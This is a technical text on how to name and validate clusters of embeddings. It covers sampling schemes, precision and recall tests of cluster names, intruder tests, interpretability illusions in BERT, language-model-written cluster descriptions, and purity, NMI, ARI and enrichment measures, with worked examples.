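The representative inputs are usually those nearest the centroid, as with the handwritten 4s in *Provenance Networks*. These inputs make a cluster look more uniform than it is. Suppose that 70% of a cluster's messages ask for refunds and 30% complain about late deliveries. The centroid then lies 30% of the way from the average refund request to the average delivery complaint. If the two groups are similarly spread out and don't overlap much, the 20 messages nearest the centroid will almost all be refund requests, and a reader who sees only those will miss the complaints.

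A random sample of a cluster's members shows its contents in roughly the right proportions. If 30% of the messages in a cluster are delivery complaints, a reader would probably see about six among 20 sampled messages. But a random sample can miss small subgroups. If 5% of the messages are about something else, a sample of 20 will include none of them 36% of the time. Random members also show little about where the cluster ends.

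Members near a cluster's boundary are almost as close to another centroid as to their own, so the analyst can find them by ranking members by the difference between those two distances. A name that doesn't fit every member will probably fail on these. But they are poor examples of the cluster as a whole, because they resemble neighbouring clusters, and different members may resemble different neighbours.

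Close non-members are the inputs from other clusters that lie nearest to this cluster's centroid. They show what the name must exclude. If every member in the sample is a polite request for a refund, the reader can't tell whether "refund requests" or "polite messages" is the better name. Finding rude refund requests just outside the cluster would suggest that tone matters as well as subject. Close non-members don't show how varied the cluster's own members are.

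A mix is therefore safer than any one kind of sample. For a cluster of several hundred inputs, a reasonable sample would be ten random members, five near the centroid, five near the boundary and ten close non-members. Random members should outnumber the other two kinds of member because the name has to describe most of the cluster. The sample should include about as many non-members as random members because a name is useful only if it distinguishes the cluster from the rest of the collection. Removing near-duplicates first also helps, since ten copies of one form letter are hardly more informative than one.

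### Writing and testing a name

A name is a prediction about inputs that its author has not read, and the analyst can test it as one:

1. Before reading anything, set aside some of the cluster's members and some other inputs at random.
2. Write a name from the mixed sample, with a sentence on what it includes and excludes.
3. Shuffle the held-out members together with the held-out non-members, some of them close to the cluster, and hide the assignments.
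4. Ask a person or a language model that has not seen the assignments to judge whether each input fits the name.
5. Compare those judgements with the clusters.

Recall and precision measure how well a name fits its cluster. Recall is the share of the cluster's members that fit the name, and precision is the share of all inputs fitting the name that belong to the cluster. In a collection of customer messages, the name "customer messages" would have perfect recall but very low precision, while "refund requests for a blue kettle" might have high precision but almost no recall.

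The test set usually contains a much larger share of members than the collection does, so precision needs a correction. If group $g$ contains $N_g$ inputs and the tester judges that a share $r_g$ of its sample fits the name, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{N_{\text{members}}\,r_{\text{members}}}{\sum_g N_g\,r_g}$$

where the sum covers the members and every group of non-members.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 customer messages, and an analyst has named a cluster of 500 of them "refund requests". A tester judges 100 messages from each of three groups.

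| Group | Messages in the group | Fit the name, out of 100 | Estimated total that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 500 | 84 | 420 |
| The 500 closest non-members | 500 | 30 | 150 |
| All other non-members | 9,000 | 2 | 180 |

Recall is 84%, and precision is 420/750, or 56%. Without the correction, precision would seem to be 84/116, or 72%.

The analyst then reads the 30 close non-members that fit the name. Most are about cancelled orders, while the members are mostly about damaged goods. The analyst changes the name to "refund requests for damaged goods" and tests it on fresh messages, because the old test set has now influenced the name. This time 78 members, 6 close non-members and none of the others fit. Recall falls to 78%, but precision rises to 390/420, or 93%.

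The 93% figure is uncertain because finding no matches among 100 distant non-members is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That rate would mean 270 more matching messages and a precision of 57%. If the tester judged 1,000 distant non-members and still found no matches, the upper limit would fall to about 0.3%, and precision would be at least 87%, ignoring uncertainty in the other counts. A language model can judge the extra messages for little money.

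A low score can come from a problem with the cluster rather than the name. Low precision may mean that the name is too broad, or that k-means has split one group into several clusters that deserve the same name. Low recall may mean that the name is too narrow, or that the cluster contains two unrelated groups. A second tester can also judge some of the same inputs to check whether the name is clear. If the two testers often disagree, the name is too vague for either score to be very meaningful.

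Even when a name scores high, another name may fit the cluster equally well. In Kroeger and Bindschaedler's experiment with coloured patches, the name "dogs" would have had a recall of 99% for a group defined by blue patches. To choose between the two names, the tester needs inputs that fit only one of them, such as dogs with red patches.

### The intruder test

Topic-model researchers had a similar problem in the 2000s. A topic model represents each topic as a set of probabilities for words and each document as a mixture of topics. Papers usually listed the most probable words of a few topics and expected readers to agree that the topics made sense. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) instead measured whether topics made sense to people.

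In "Reading Tea Leaves" (Chang et al., 2009), people saw six words in random order and had to pick the one that did not belong. Five were the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another. With "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". With "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", people can only guess. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, which would be about 17% if everyone guessed.

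Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid workers did each task. The correlated topic model was usually best at predicting unseen documents but did worst on the intruder test. A better statistical fit did not make the topics easier to understand. This is also a reason not to rely on silhouette scores to find clusters that people can name.

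To apply the test to clusters, the analyst can show five members of a cluster and one input from outside it. The five should be chosen at random, because the inputs nearest the centroid, which are similar to a topic's most probable words, will make the cluster seem more coherent than it is. Taking the intruder from a neighbouring cluster makes the test harder and more informative.

The intruder test measures coherence, meaning whether the members visibly share something that the intruder lacks. It does not measure whether the name is correct, because the people taking it never see the name. People shown five dogs with blue patches and a cat with a red one would pick out the cat whether the analyst had named the cluster "dogs" or "blue patches". A low score doesn't prove that a cluster is meaningless, since its members may share something that people rarely notice, such as sentence length.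 The test works best as a quick first check, because if nobody can find the intruder, a short name is unlikely to do well on held-out inputs.

Chang and colleagues' second task comes closer to testing a name. People read the title and opening sentences of a document and saw four topics, each represented by eight words. Three were the document's main topics according to the model, and people had to identify the fourth. This tests whether a topic's description suits the documents that the model has assigned to it.

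### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

A pattern can be obvious in one collection of texts and absent from another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT. They studied single neurons in the last layer rather than clusters. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

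For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Looking at only one dataset would have given a clear but mistaken idea of what the neuron responded to. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

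Bolukbasi and colleagues then compared neurons with random directions in the embedding space and with random sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether the sentences they saw were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

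The annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, even though a random direction has no special role in the network. So finding a pattern in a neuron was not evidence that the neuron represented anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each dataset occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction differ between datasets. Neighbouring sentences are similar to one another, so ten sentences from the same extreme region will usually share something. Finally, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others, at rates from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. Some directions were still meaningful. In about 2% of the pairs of neurons and common words they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four datasets.

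This is partly encouraging for clustering, because most of the patterns came from groups of neighbouring sentences, which k-means is designed to find. But the patterns also depended on the dataset, and the same is true of clusters. If a cluster of Quora questions is named "meanings of songs", k-means could still assign it Wikipedia sentences that have nothing to do with songs. When an analyst applies existing clusters to a new source of data, the names need testing again.

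Later research has largely accepted that one description often isn't enough for a neuron. Feldhus and Kopf report that researchers have moved towards learned features meant to have a single meaning, and methods that give one unit several descriptions. Researchers now commonly test a description on both inputs that match it and inputs that don't. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives a similar warning about simplified versions of a network.

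### Conclusions that people drew from groups of images

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested what people conclude from groups that an algorithm has found. They studied slice discovery, which searches for groups of inputs on which a model makes unusually many errors. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, did this by clustering image embeddings together with information about the errors. Johnson and colleagues also made groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison.

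The model's task was to detect objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 images from each of 12 groups and described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues then collected new images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that type of object. For 44 of the hypotheses, they could not find enough matching images.

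Of the remaining hypotheses, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The tools therefore helped somewhat, but about half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

The students had no good way to tell which hypotheses were correct. On average, they marked about 13 of the 20 images in a group as matching their description for both tools, compared with 9 for random errors, and they found the tools' groups easier to describe. But the number of matching images did not predict whether a description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall.

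The likely reason is how the tools choose images. Suppose a model misses one in ten trains photographed in snow. A tool that looks for errors could fill a group with those failures. The group would be coherent but unrepresentative, so a reader would conclude that the model can't recognize trains in snow, although it usually can.

People also disagreed. Three students described each group, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the tools' groups and three different descriptions for 30%. All three students identified "broccoli on pizza", one of the clearer groups.

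These percentages don't estimate how often cluster names are wrong. The students had to say where the model failed, which is a stronger claim than saying what a group contains, since a description could suit all 20 images and still be wrong about the model. Ordinary k-means also doesn't select for errors. But reading only the top of a ranked list carries a similar risk in both cases, and several students asked to see more than the top 20 images. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people examples that contradict their hypothesis. For a cluster name, these would be members that don't fit the name and non-members that do.

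### What to put in a language model's prompt

Naming 500 clusters by hand would take weeks, so language models now do much of the naming. They can receive example inputs, statistics about the cluster, or descriptions written by another model, and the choice affects the kinds of mistakes they make.

*LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts for GPT-5-mini on tables of data about penguins, bank customers, foods and shoppers. The first prompt contained summary statistics for the selected group and for everything else, the second a 20% sample of the rows, and the third all the rows.

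The model's descriptions were most reliable when it was given the statistics. When given a sample, it tended to call a trait "very common" even if every member had it, and in one trial it left out the customers' bank balance, which clearly separated the group from the rest. It also added themes that the data did not support. When given the full data, it wrote richer prose but made less precise comparisons, and two of the four tables were too large to fit in the prompt.

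None of the prompts helped with a group of penguins that contained several species. The model described the group as variable or mixed but did not identify the species. Averages are particularly likely to hide this kind of mixture, since the mean of two different groups may describe neither of them.

These results don't transfer directly to embeddings, because an embedding's coordinates, unlike a table's columns, usually have no meanings. For clusters of text, the analyst would have to calculate statistics separately, such as length, language and unusually frequent words. Giving the model both these statistics and a mixed sample of texts seems sensible, though Buchmüller and colleagues did not test combinations.

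### NetBurst's cluster descriptions

Guthula, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETBURST*, describe clusters entirely from statistics. Their network produces an embedding of how the traffic at one internet address rises and falls over time. They ran k-means with k=500 on the embeddings of about 54,000 addresses, then calculated some 770 standard statistics for each address's traffic. For every cluster $c$, they scored each statistic $f$ and added up the highest scores:

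$$I_c=\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{top}}\mathrm{CKA}_{c,f}\cdot\tilde d_{c,f}$$

The first factor, CKA, measures alignment, which is high if addresses in the cluster with similar embeddings also have similar values of the statistic. The second, $\tilde d$, measures discrimination as the distance between the cluster's average and the overall average, in standard deviations, rescaled so that the largest value is 1. Using alignment alone would produce generic descriptions that suit every cluster, and using discrimination alone could produce descriptions based on something the embeddings do not encode.

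Claude Opus 4.6 then received the names of the five best statistics and their averages, but none of the traffic data. Guthula and colleagues generated each description ten times and kept the most stable wording. The highest-scoring cluster (0.39) was described as "Frequent moderate bursts with rapid transitions", and the lowest-scoring (0.0005) as "Rare extreme spikes on an otherwise quiet background". The scores differ by a factor of about 800, but the descriptions are worded with equal confidence, so a reader who saw them without the scores would not know which to trust.

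To check the descriptions, Guthula and colleagues drew ten random members from each of five clusters and plotted the best and worst matches to each cluster's averages. In the two highest-scoring clusters, both members showed the behaviour described. In the two lowest-scoring ones, the worst match looked clearly different. They repeated this with embeddings from Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon. In its highest-scoring cluster, one member had regular spikes and the other was almost flat, so no single description could have covered both. Plotting the worst match among ten random members takes little effort and would suit most kinds of data.

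The score rates the choice of statistics, not the sentence the language model writes from them. Guthula and colleagues have not yet compared the score with the judgement of network operators, so it is unclear how high a score has to be for a description to be useful.

### Scoring names by prediction

The most common way to score a description written by a language model is to have another model make predictions from it. Feldhus and Kopf trace this method to work at OpenAI in 2023, in which GPT-4 described the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Another language model, the simulator, read each description and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

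*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to name clusters of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It groups neurons according to which words in the prompt affect them and which answers they make more or less likely. For each cluster, a language model writes 20 candidate descriptions of the words that affect it, a simulator scores them, and ADAG keeps the best one. It describes the cluster's effects on answers in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a short label.

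Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight hand-built clusters. For the words that affect a cluster, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For the effects on answers, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because its score is the best of 20 attempts and the simulator made its predictions on the same prompts that the descriptions came from. The descriptions could do worse on new prompts.

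They also checked some labels by switching clusters off. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model normally gave Austin a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", Austin's probability fell to 52.7% and Oklahoma's rose to 22.1%, which fits the label well. Switching off most of the other clusters hardly changed the answer, so the check provides little evidence about their labels.

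Some pipelines do not score the final cluster names. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a platform called Transluce, which describes each neuron, groups the descriptions by similarity and has a language model write a title for each group. A simulator scores the neuron descriptions, but nothing tests the titles against the neurons' activity, so errors in the descriptions can pass into the titles.

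Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high simulator score may reflect the simulator's skill at recognizing patterns instead of the quality of the description. They also describe tests based on purity (whether a description covers only the right inputs) and coverage (whether it covers all of them). These are close to precision and recall, and are easier to interpret than a correlation.

### Names that are too general or too specific

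Language models often write cluster names that are too broad, as Feldhus and Kopf note. A summary that is true of every input in the prompt may be just as true of the inputs outside the cluster, and the model can't detect this if the prompt contains only members. The opposite mistake is to name a cluster after a detail that happens to appear in the examples.

ADAG's labels include likely cases of both. The appendix lists the same clusters twice, and the labels differ:

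| Label in one list | Label in the other |
|---|---|
| Western state capitals | Montana capitals |
| Massachusetts state abbreviations | State abbreviations |
| Iowa Cedar Rapids | Iowa geography |
| Huntington state names | West North |

"Montana capitals" is presumably too specific, since Montana has only one capital, but the labels alone don't show which of the others are better. The longer descriptions behind the labels help a little. For the cluster labelled both "Massachusetts state abbreviations" and "state abbreviations", the description mentions abbreviations for several states, which favours the broader label. Only a test on further prompts could show for certain which labels are better.

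A prompt that asks a language model to name a cluster should also include nearby inputs from outside the cluster, labeled as non-members, and ask what distinguishes the members from them. It should allow the model to answer that the members have nothing in common. If the analyst generates several names and keeps the one with the best precision and recall, the final scores should come from a new set of held-out inputs, because the best of 20 names will owe part of its score to luck. A person should also sort some of the inputs by whether they fit the name, because two language models may interpret a vague name in the same way and so give it a high score, even though most readers would take it to mean something else.

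## Comparing clusters with external labels

Many datasets already include labels for each input, such as its topic, source or date. Comparing the clusters with these labels covers every input without anyone having to read them, while testing a cluster's name covers only a few hundred inputs. The comparison works only if the labels are external, meaning that they were not used in the clustering or, ideally, in training the network.

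### The table of clusters and labels

The comparison starts with a contingency table, which has a row for each cluster and a column for each label and gives the number of inputs in every combination. Here are two collections of 100 inputs, each in two clusters of 50:

| | First collection: label A | First collection: label B | Second collection: label A | Second collection: label B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
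| Cluster 1 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Cluster 2 | 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 |

In the first collection, the clusters follow the labels fairly well. In the second, both clusters have the same mix of labels, so knowing an input's cluster doesn't help predict its label.

Such a table is worth reading both by row and by column. Each row shows the share of a cluster that has each label, and each column shows the share of a label's items that fall in each cluster. A cluster could be 95% French and still contain only a tenth of the French texts. A table with dozens of clusters and labels is hard to read, so most papers reduce it to a single number.

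### Purity, normalized mutual information and ARI

Purity is the share of inputs that carry the most common label of their cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of inputs in cluster $i$ with label $j$, and $N$ is the total. It is 0.80 for the first collection and 0.90 for the second, so it ranks the useless clustering higher. The reason is that 90% of all inputs in the second collection have label A. Purity can never be lower than the share of the most common label, and a paper that reports purity should give that share too.

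*Influence of various text embeddings on clustering performance in NLP* (Saha, 2023) ran k-means on embeddings of 1,177 Amazon reviews and compared the clusters with the star ratings. Purity was around 0.65, but the adjusted Rand index (ARI) was close to zero. Most of the reviews had high ratings, so a purity of 0.65 may be little better than the minimum possible for this dataset.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much the cluster reduces uncertainty about the label. With $a_i$ inputs in cluster $i$ and $b_j$ inputs with label $j$, the mutual information is

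$$I=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

and the usual normalization divides it by the average entropy of the two groupings:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I}{\tfrac12\,(H_{\text{clusters}}+H_{\text{labels}})},\qquad H_{\text{clusters}}=-\sum_i\frac{a_i}{N}\log\frac{a_i}{N}$$

with $H_{\text{labels}}$ defined in the same way from the $b_j$. NMI is 0.28 for the first collection and exactly 0 for the second.

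The ARI looks at pairs of inputs. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the clusters and the labels agree, either because both put the two inputs together or because both keep them apart. Much of this agreement comes from chance. In the textbook example in Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering*, with 17 documents in three clusters, the Rand index is 0.68, but correcting for chance reduces it to 0.24. *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (2019) describes the most popular correction, which is to subtract the expected value and rescale so that perfect agreement still scores 1. For the Rand index this gives

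$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{\binom N2}$$

where $S=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}2$ is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, $A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}2$ the number that share a cluster, and $B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}2$ the number that share a label. $E$ is the value of $S$ to expect if the labels were shuffled.

In the first collection, $S$ is 1,650, $A$ and $B$ are both 2,450, and $E$ is about 1,213. The ARI is therefore 437/1,237, or 0.35. In the second, $S$ is 2,000 and $E$ is about 2,005, so the ARI is just below zero.

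The number of clusters also affects the three measures differently. The last two rows of this table use 100 inputs with 50 of each label.

| Clustering | Purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Second collection | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Four clusters of 25, each with a single label | 1 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 100 clusters of one input each | 1 | 0.26 | 0 |

Putting every input in its own cluster gives perfect purity and an NMI almost as high as that of the first collection. The Stanford NLP Group recommends NMI for comparing different numbers of clusters because the entropy in its denominator grows with the number of clusters, but this correction is incomplete. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) cites research that found that all versions of NMI drift as the number of clusters rises. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) solves this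 by subtracting the expected mutual information from the top and bottom of the fraction. AMI is 0 for the 100 single-input clusters and about 0.27 for the first collection.

Each of the four clusters of 25 contains only one label, yet the ARI is only 0.49 because the clustering separates many pairs that share a label. A low ARI can therefore mean that the clusters are finer than the labels, which the contingency table would show. ARI also gives large clusters most of the weight, since a cluster twice the size has about four times as many pairs. According to the 2025 review, researchers disagree on whether a measure should do this.

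A score can be reliably above chance and still be low. With thousands of inputs, even an AMI of 0.02 could be far outside the range expected by chance. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares k-means clusters of language-model embeddings with categories that people use, and reports agreement significantly above chance by AMI, NMI and ARI. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes a similar comparison for token embeddings taken before the model adds any context, and interprets an AMI of around 0.1 as only weak recovery of the human categories.

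### Enrichment over the base rate

A single score for the whole table does not show which clusters go with which labels. Enrichment does, by dividing a label's share of the cluster by its share of the whole collection:

$$\text{enrichment}_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}/a_i}{b_j/N}$$

The enrichment of label A in cluster 1 is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6, in the first collection and 0.90/0.90, or 1, in the second. Enrichment is most useful for rare labels, which count toward purity only if they are the most common label in a cluster.

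Suppose 2% of 10,000 messages mention a lawsuit, and a cluster of 100 messages contains six of them. A random set of 100 would contain two on average, so the enrichment is 3. The chance that a random set would contain six or more is about 0.015. This p-value is valid, unlike one for the distance between two clusters, because the clustering did not use the label.

But analysts rarely test only one label on one cluster. With 30 clusters and 40 labels there are 1,200 comparisons, and if all of them were like this one, about 18 would reach six messages by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.00004. The cluster would then need ten lawsuit messages to pass, an enrichment of 5.

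Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false result, which is stricter than most exploratory work requires. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(r)}\le 0.05\,\frac{r}{m}$$

and reports that one and all the smaller ones.

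Both methods start from p-values that treat the inputs as independent. If some customers sent several messages, shuffling the labels between customers instead of between messages better shows what chance can produce. In very large collections, an enrichment of 1.02 can be highly significant but too small to matter. The size of the enrichment and the counts behind it are therefore more informative than the p-value.

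### The BERT concept study

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* compared clusters with people's judgements and with existing labels. The researchers took 250,000 random sentences from news articles and removed grammatical words such as "the" and words that were too rare or too common. This left about 210,000 tokens. They ran the sentences through BERT and used Ward's method to cluster the token vectors from each of its 12 layers.

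Neither the elbow method nor silhouette scores gave reliable results, so the number of clusters was chosen based on cluster size. It was set at 1,000 to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words.

Three annotators then looked at 279 random clusters from the last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged whether it was meaningful. After the researchers settled disagreements, 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) counted as meaningful. For 187 clusters, the annotators also judged whether merging the cluster with its neighbour in the tree would form a meaningful larger group, and the answer was yes for 142.

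Some clusters reflected distinctions that standard label sets lack. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour in the tree contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. Land animals, sea animals and flying animals had separate clusters. Another cluster contained words for women, such as "Moms" and "Granny", along with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". It also included the word "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that did not mention anyone's sex.

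The annotators' raw agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful was 92%, but most answers were yes, so they would often have agreed by chance. Purity is misleading for the same reason when one label is common. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. This value is somewhat inflated because it compares each annotator with the final decision, which that annotator helped make.

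The 87% figure would be easier to interpret with a baseline like that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose annotators also judged random sets of sentences. Random groups of words would probably have scored much lower, but without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the figure reflects the annotators' willingness to find a theme.

For the comparison with existing labels, the researchers counted a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label. These are the results for all 1,000 clusters in the last layer:

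| Type of label | Clusters that matched |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30% |
| Casing, such as an initial capital | 23% |
| Semantic tag | 10% |
| Grammatical category in a finer scheme (CCG) | 8.7% |
| Position in a phrase | 6.3% |
| WordNet category | 3.9% |
| First word of a sentence | 3.5% |
| Shared sequence of letters | 2.0% |
| Psychological word category (LIWC) | 1.5% |
| Suffix | 0.5% |

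The percentages overlap, since a cluster of surnames could match both a part of speech and a casing pattern. They also depend on the layer. Clusters in the lowest layers more often matched labels based on shared letters, and grammatical labels matched most often in the middle and upper layers.

When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the share of matches rose from 30% to 50%, and they concluded that BERT had learned these broad classes. But merging tags can never reduce the number of matches, so some of the rise was inevitable, and merging the tags into nine random classes would have shown how much. The tags also came from classifiers built on BERT, so some of the tagging errors may follow the same groupings as the clusters and inflate the share of matches.

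*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* extended the comparison to seven models. Averaged over layers, the share of clusters that matched at least one label ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. XLNet had a lower share than BERT even though it beats BERT on a standard set of language tasks, so a higher share did not mean a better model. Much of XLM-R's high score came from clusters of words with letters in common, probably because the model splits words into many small pieces. Because the total counts shared letters and parts of speech alike, it is a poor measure of how much grammar a model has learned.

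### When a cluster matches no label

A cluster that matches no existing label may represent a distinction that nobody thought to label, or it may be a poor cluster. The contingency table looks the same in both cases. The BERT researchers found one unmatched cluster of compound words, which are easy to recognize but had no label of their own, and another that made no sense to them.

Many of the unmatched clusters captured familiar concepts that no single label covered. One cluster mixed singular and plural nouns for foods and plants, so it failed to match either "singular noun" or "plural noun" at 90%, though "noun" would have fit. In the follow-up, a combination of three existing labels could explain most of the unmatched clusters. It makes sense to try such combinations before claiming a new concept. Errors in the labels can also cause mismatches, and a reader can check for them by looking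 at a few dozen inputs.

If no combination fits, the claim of a new concept needs other evidence, such as the same cluster appearing in other data and a name that also fits new inputs. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform behind the BERT dataset. The platform automatically labels clusters that fit existing categories. This saves work, but annotators who see a conventional label first may be less likely to notice a distinction that the label misses.

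Embeddings may also contain the labelled information even when their clusters don't match the labels. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) makes this point about its own test, which applies k-means to a model's activations, with k equal to the number of emotion labels, and measures the agreement between clusters and labels by AMI. Emotion could lie along a direction with too little variance to affect k-means, and a classifier trained on the labels might still find it.

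### Clusters that follow the source or the language

A match with a label can also be misleading if the cluster reflects a confounder rather than the label itself. A confounder is a property that tends to occur with the label, like the blue patches on the pictures of dogs. Common confounders in text are source, length and language.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, give the example of a political scientist who pools senators' tweets with summaries of bills and clusters them to find topics. Many of the clusters consist mainly of tweets or mainly of bill summaries. One likely reason is that embedding models often train on batches from a single source. A model trained this way learns to tell apart texts within a source, but is not trained to place a tweet near a bill summary on the same subject.

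The effect can be very strong. Fan and colleagues embedded summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French with a multilingual model, and the first principal component separated the two languages almost exactly. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) ran k-means on such summaries in German, French and Italian, choosing k by silhouette score. The clusters matched the three languages so closely that using them in place of the true language labels in later steps caused no measurable loss. An analyst who expected three areas of law would have wrongly taken the good silhouette peak as evidence of them.

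Whether this happens depends on the embedding model. Kiepura and colleagues also clustered summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources. The silhouette score was highest at k=2 for both models they compared, but the ARI between clusters and sources was 0.85 with E5-small and near zero with MiniLM. Researchers therefore have to repeat the check for confounders with every new embedding model, even on the same texts.

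### Checking within each source

The most direct way to check a suspected confounder is to make a separate table for each of its values. In this made-up example, an analyst has clustered 500 tweets and 500 bill summaries and named cluster 1 "criticism of politicians". The table gives the number of documents that contain such criticism.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 365 of 500 (73%) | 85 of 500 (17%) |
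| Tweets only | 360 of 450 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Bill summaries only | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |

The clusters separate tweets from bill summaries, and tweets contain more criticism. As a result, criticism is more than four times as common in cluster 1 as in the other cluster overall, but it is equally common in both clusters among tweets alone and among bill summaries alone.

A version of enrichment can take this into account. If cluster $i$ contains $n_{is}$ inputs from source $s$, and a share $r_{js}$ of all inputs from that source has label $j$, then

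$$\text{adjusted enrichment}_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_s n_{is}\,r_{js}}$$

For cluster 1, the plain enrichment is 0.73/0.45, or about 1.6. The adjusted figure is 365/(450 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.1), which is 1. For a continuous confounder such as length, the analyst can divide the inputs into five or ten bands and treat each band as a source.

The check needs enough inputs from each source in each cluster. If cluster 1 contained only tweets and cluster 2 only bills, the analyst could not separate the effect of the source from that of criticism without other texts, such as polite tweets or angry official documents. The analyst could also cluster each source separately. If a similar group of critical texts appears in both, the source cannot be the explanation.

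Fan and colleagues instead removed the source from the embeddings before clustering. Their method looks for the linear map $P$ that changes the embeddings $X$ as little as possible while leaving them uncorrelated with the source $C$:

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,C)=0$$

The method was tested on newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders with 21 topic labels, using k-means with k=21. With all three sources together, the purity of the MiniLM clusters rose from 0.27 to 0.41, and their adjusted Rand index (ARI) with the topics rose from 0.10 to 0.21. Purity improved for all ten embedding models and every combination of sources, though in a few cases hardly at all.

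Removing a confounder can also remove information about the topic. If most texts about taxation are bills, removing the difference between bills and tweets removes some of what distinguishes taxation. The map removes only linear traces of the confounder. After Kiepura and colleagues used the true labels to remove language from the Swiss summaries, a linear classifier could barely detect it, scoring 0.58 where 0.5 is chance, but a small neural network still scored 0.92. It is therefore worth comparing the new clusters with the confounder again.

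### A high score from a distorted embedding

In cell biology, the usual confounder is the batch, meaning the laboratory or run that produced the measurements. Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025), in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, showed that an embedding can get excellent scores on standard measures of batch mixing and agreement with cell types and still misrepresent the biology.

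Islander is a small network trained to predict each cell's type from its gene activity. Its embedding is the 16 values of its last hidden layer. It was compared with 13 other methods on 11 collections, with 3.5 million cells in all, using 12 common measures. These included the NMI and ARI between k-means clusters and the cell types, and silhouette scores with the cell types as clusters. Islander had the best overall score on every collection.

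Islander's success is not surprising, because it was trained on the same cells and labels that were later used to score it. The labels were external to k-means but not to the embedding. The results for fetal lung cells, which had 144 types, also illustrate how much the choice of measure matters when there are many groups. K-means on Islander's embedding had an NMI of 0.90 but an ARI of only 0.45, while k-means on plain principal components had an NMI of 0.72 and an ARI of 0.24.

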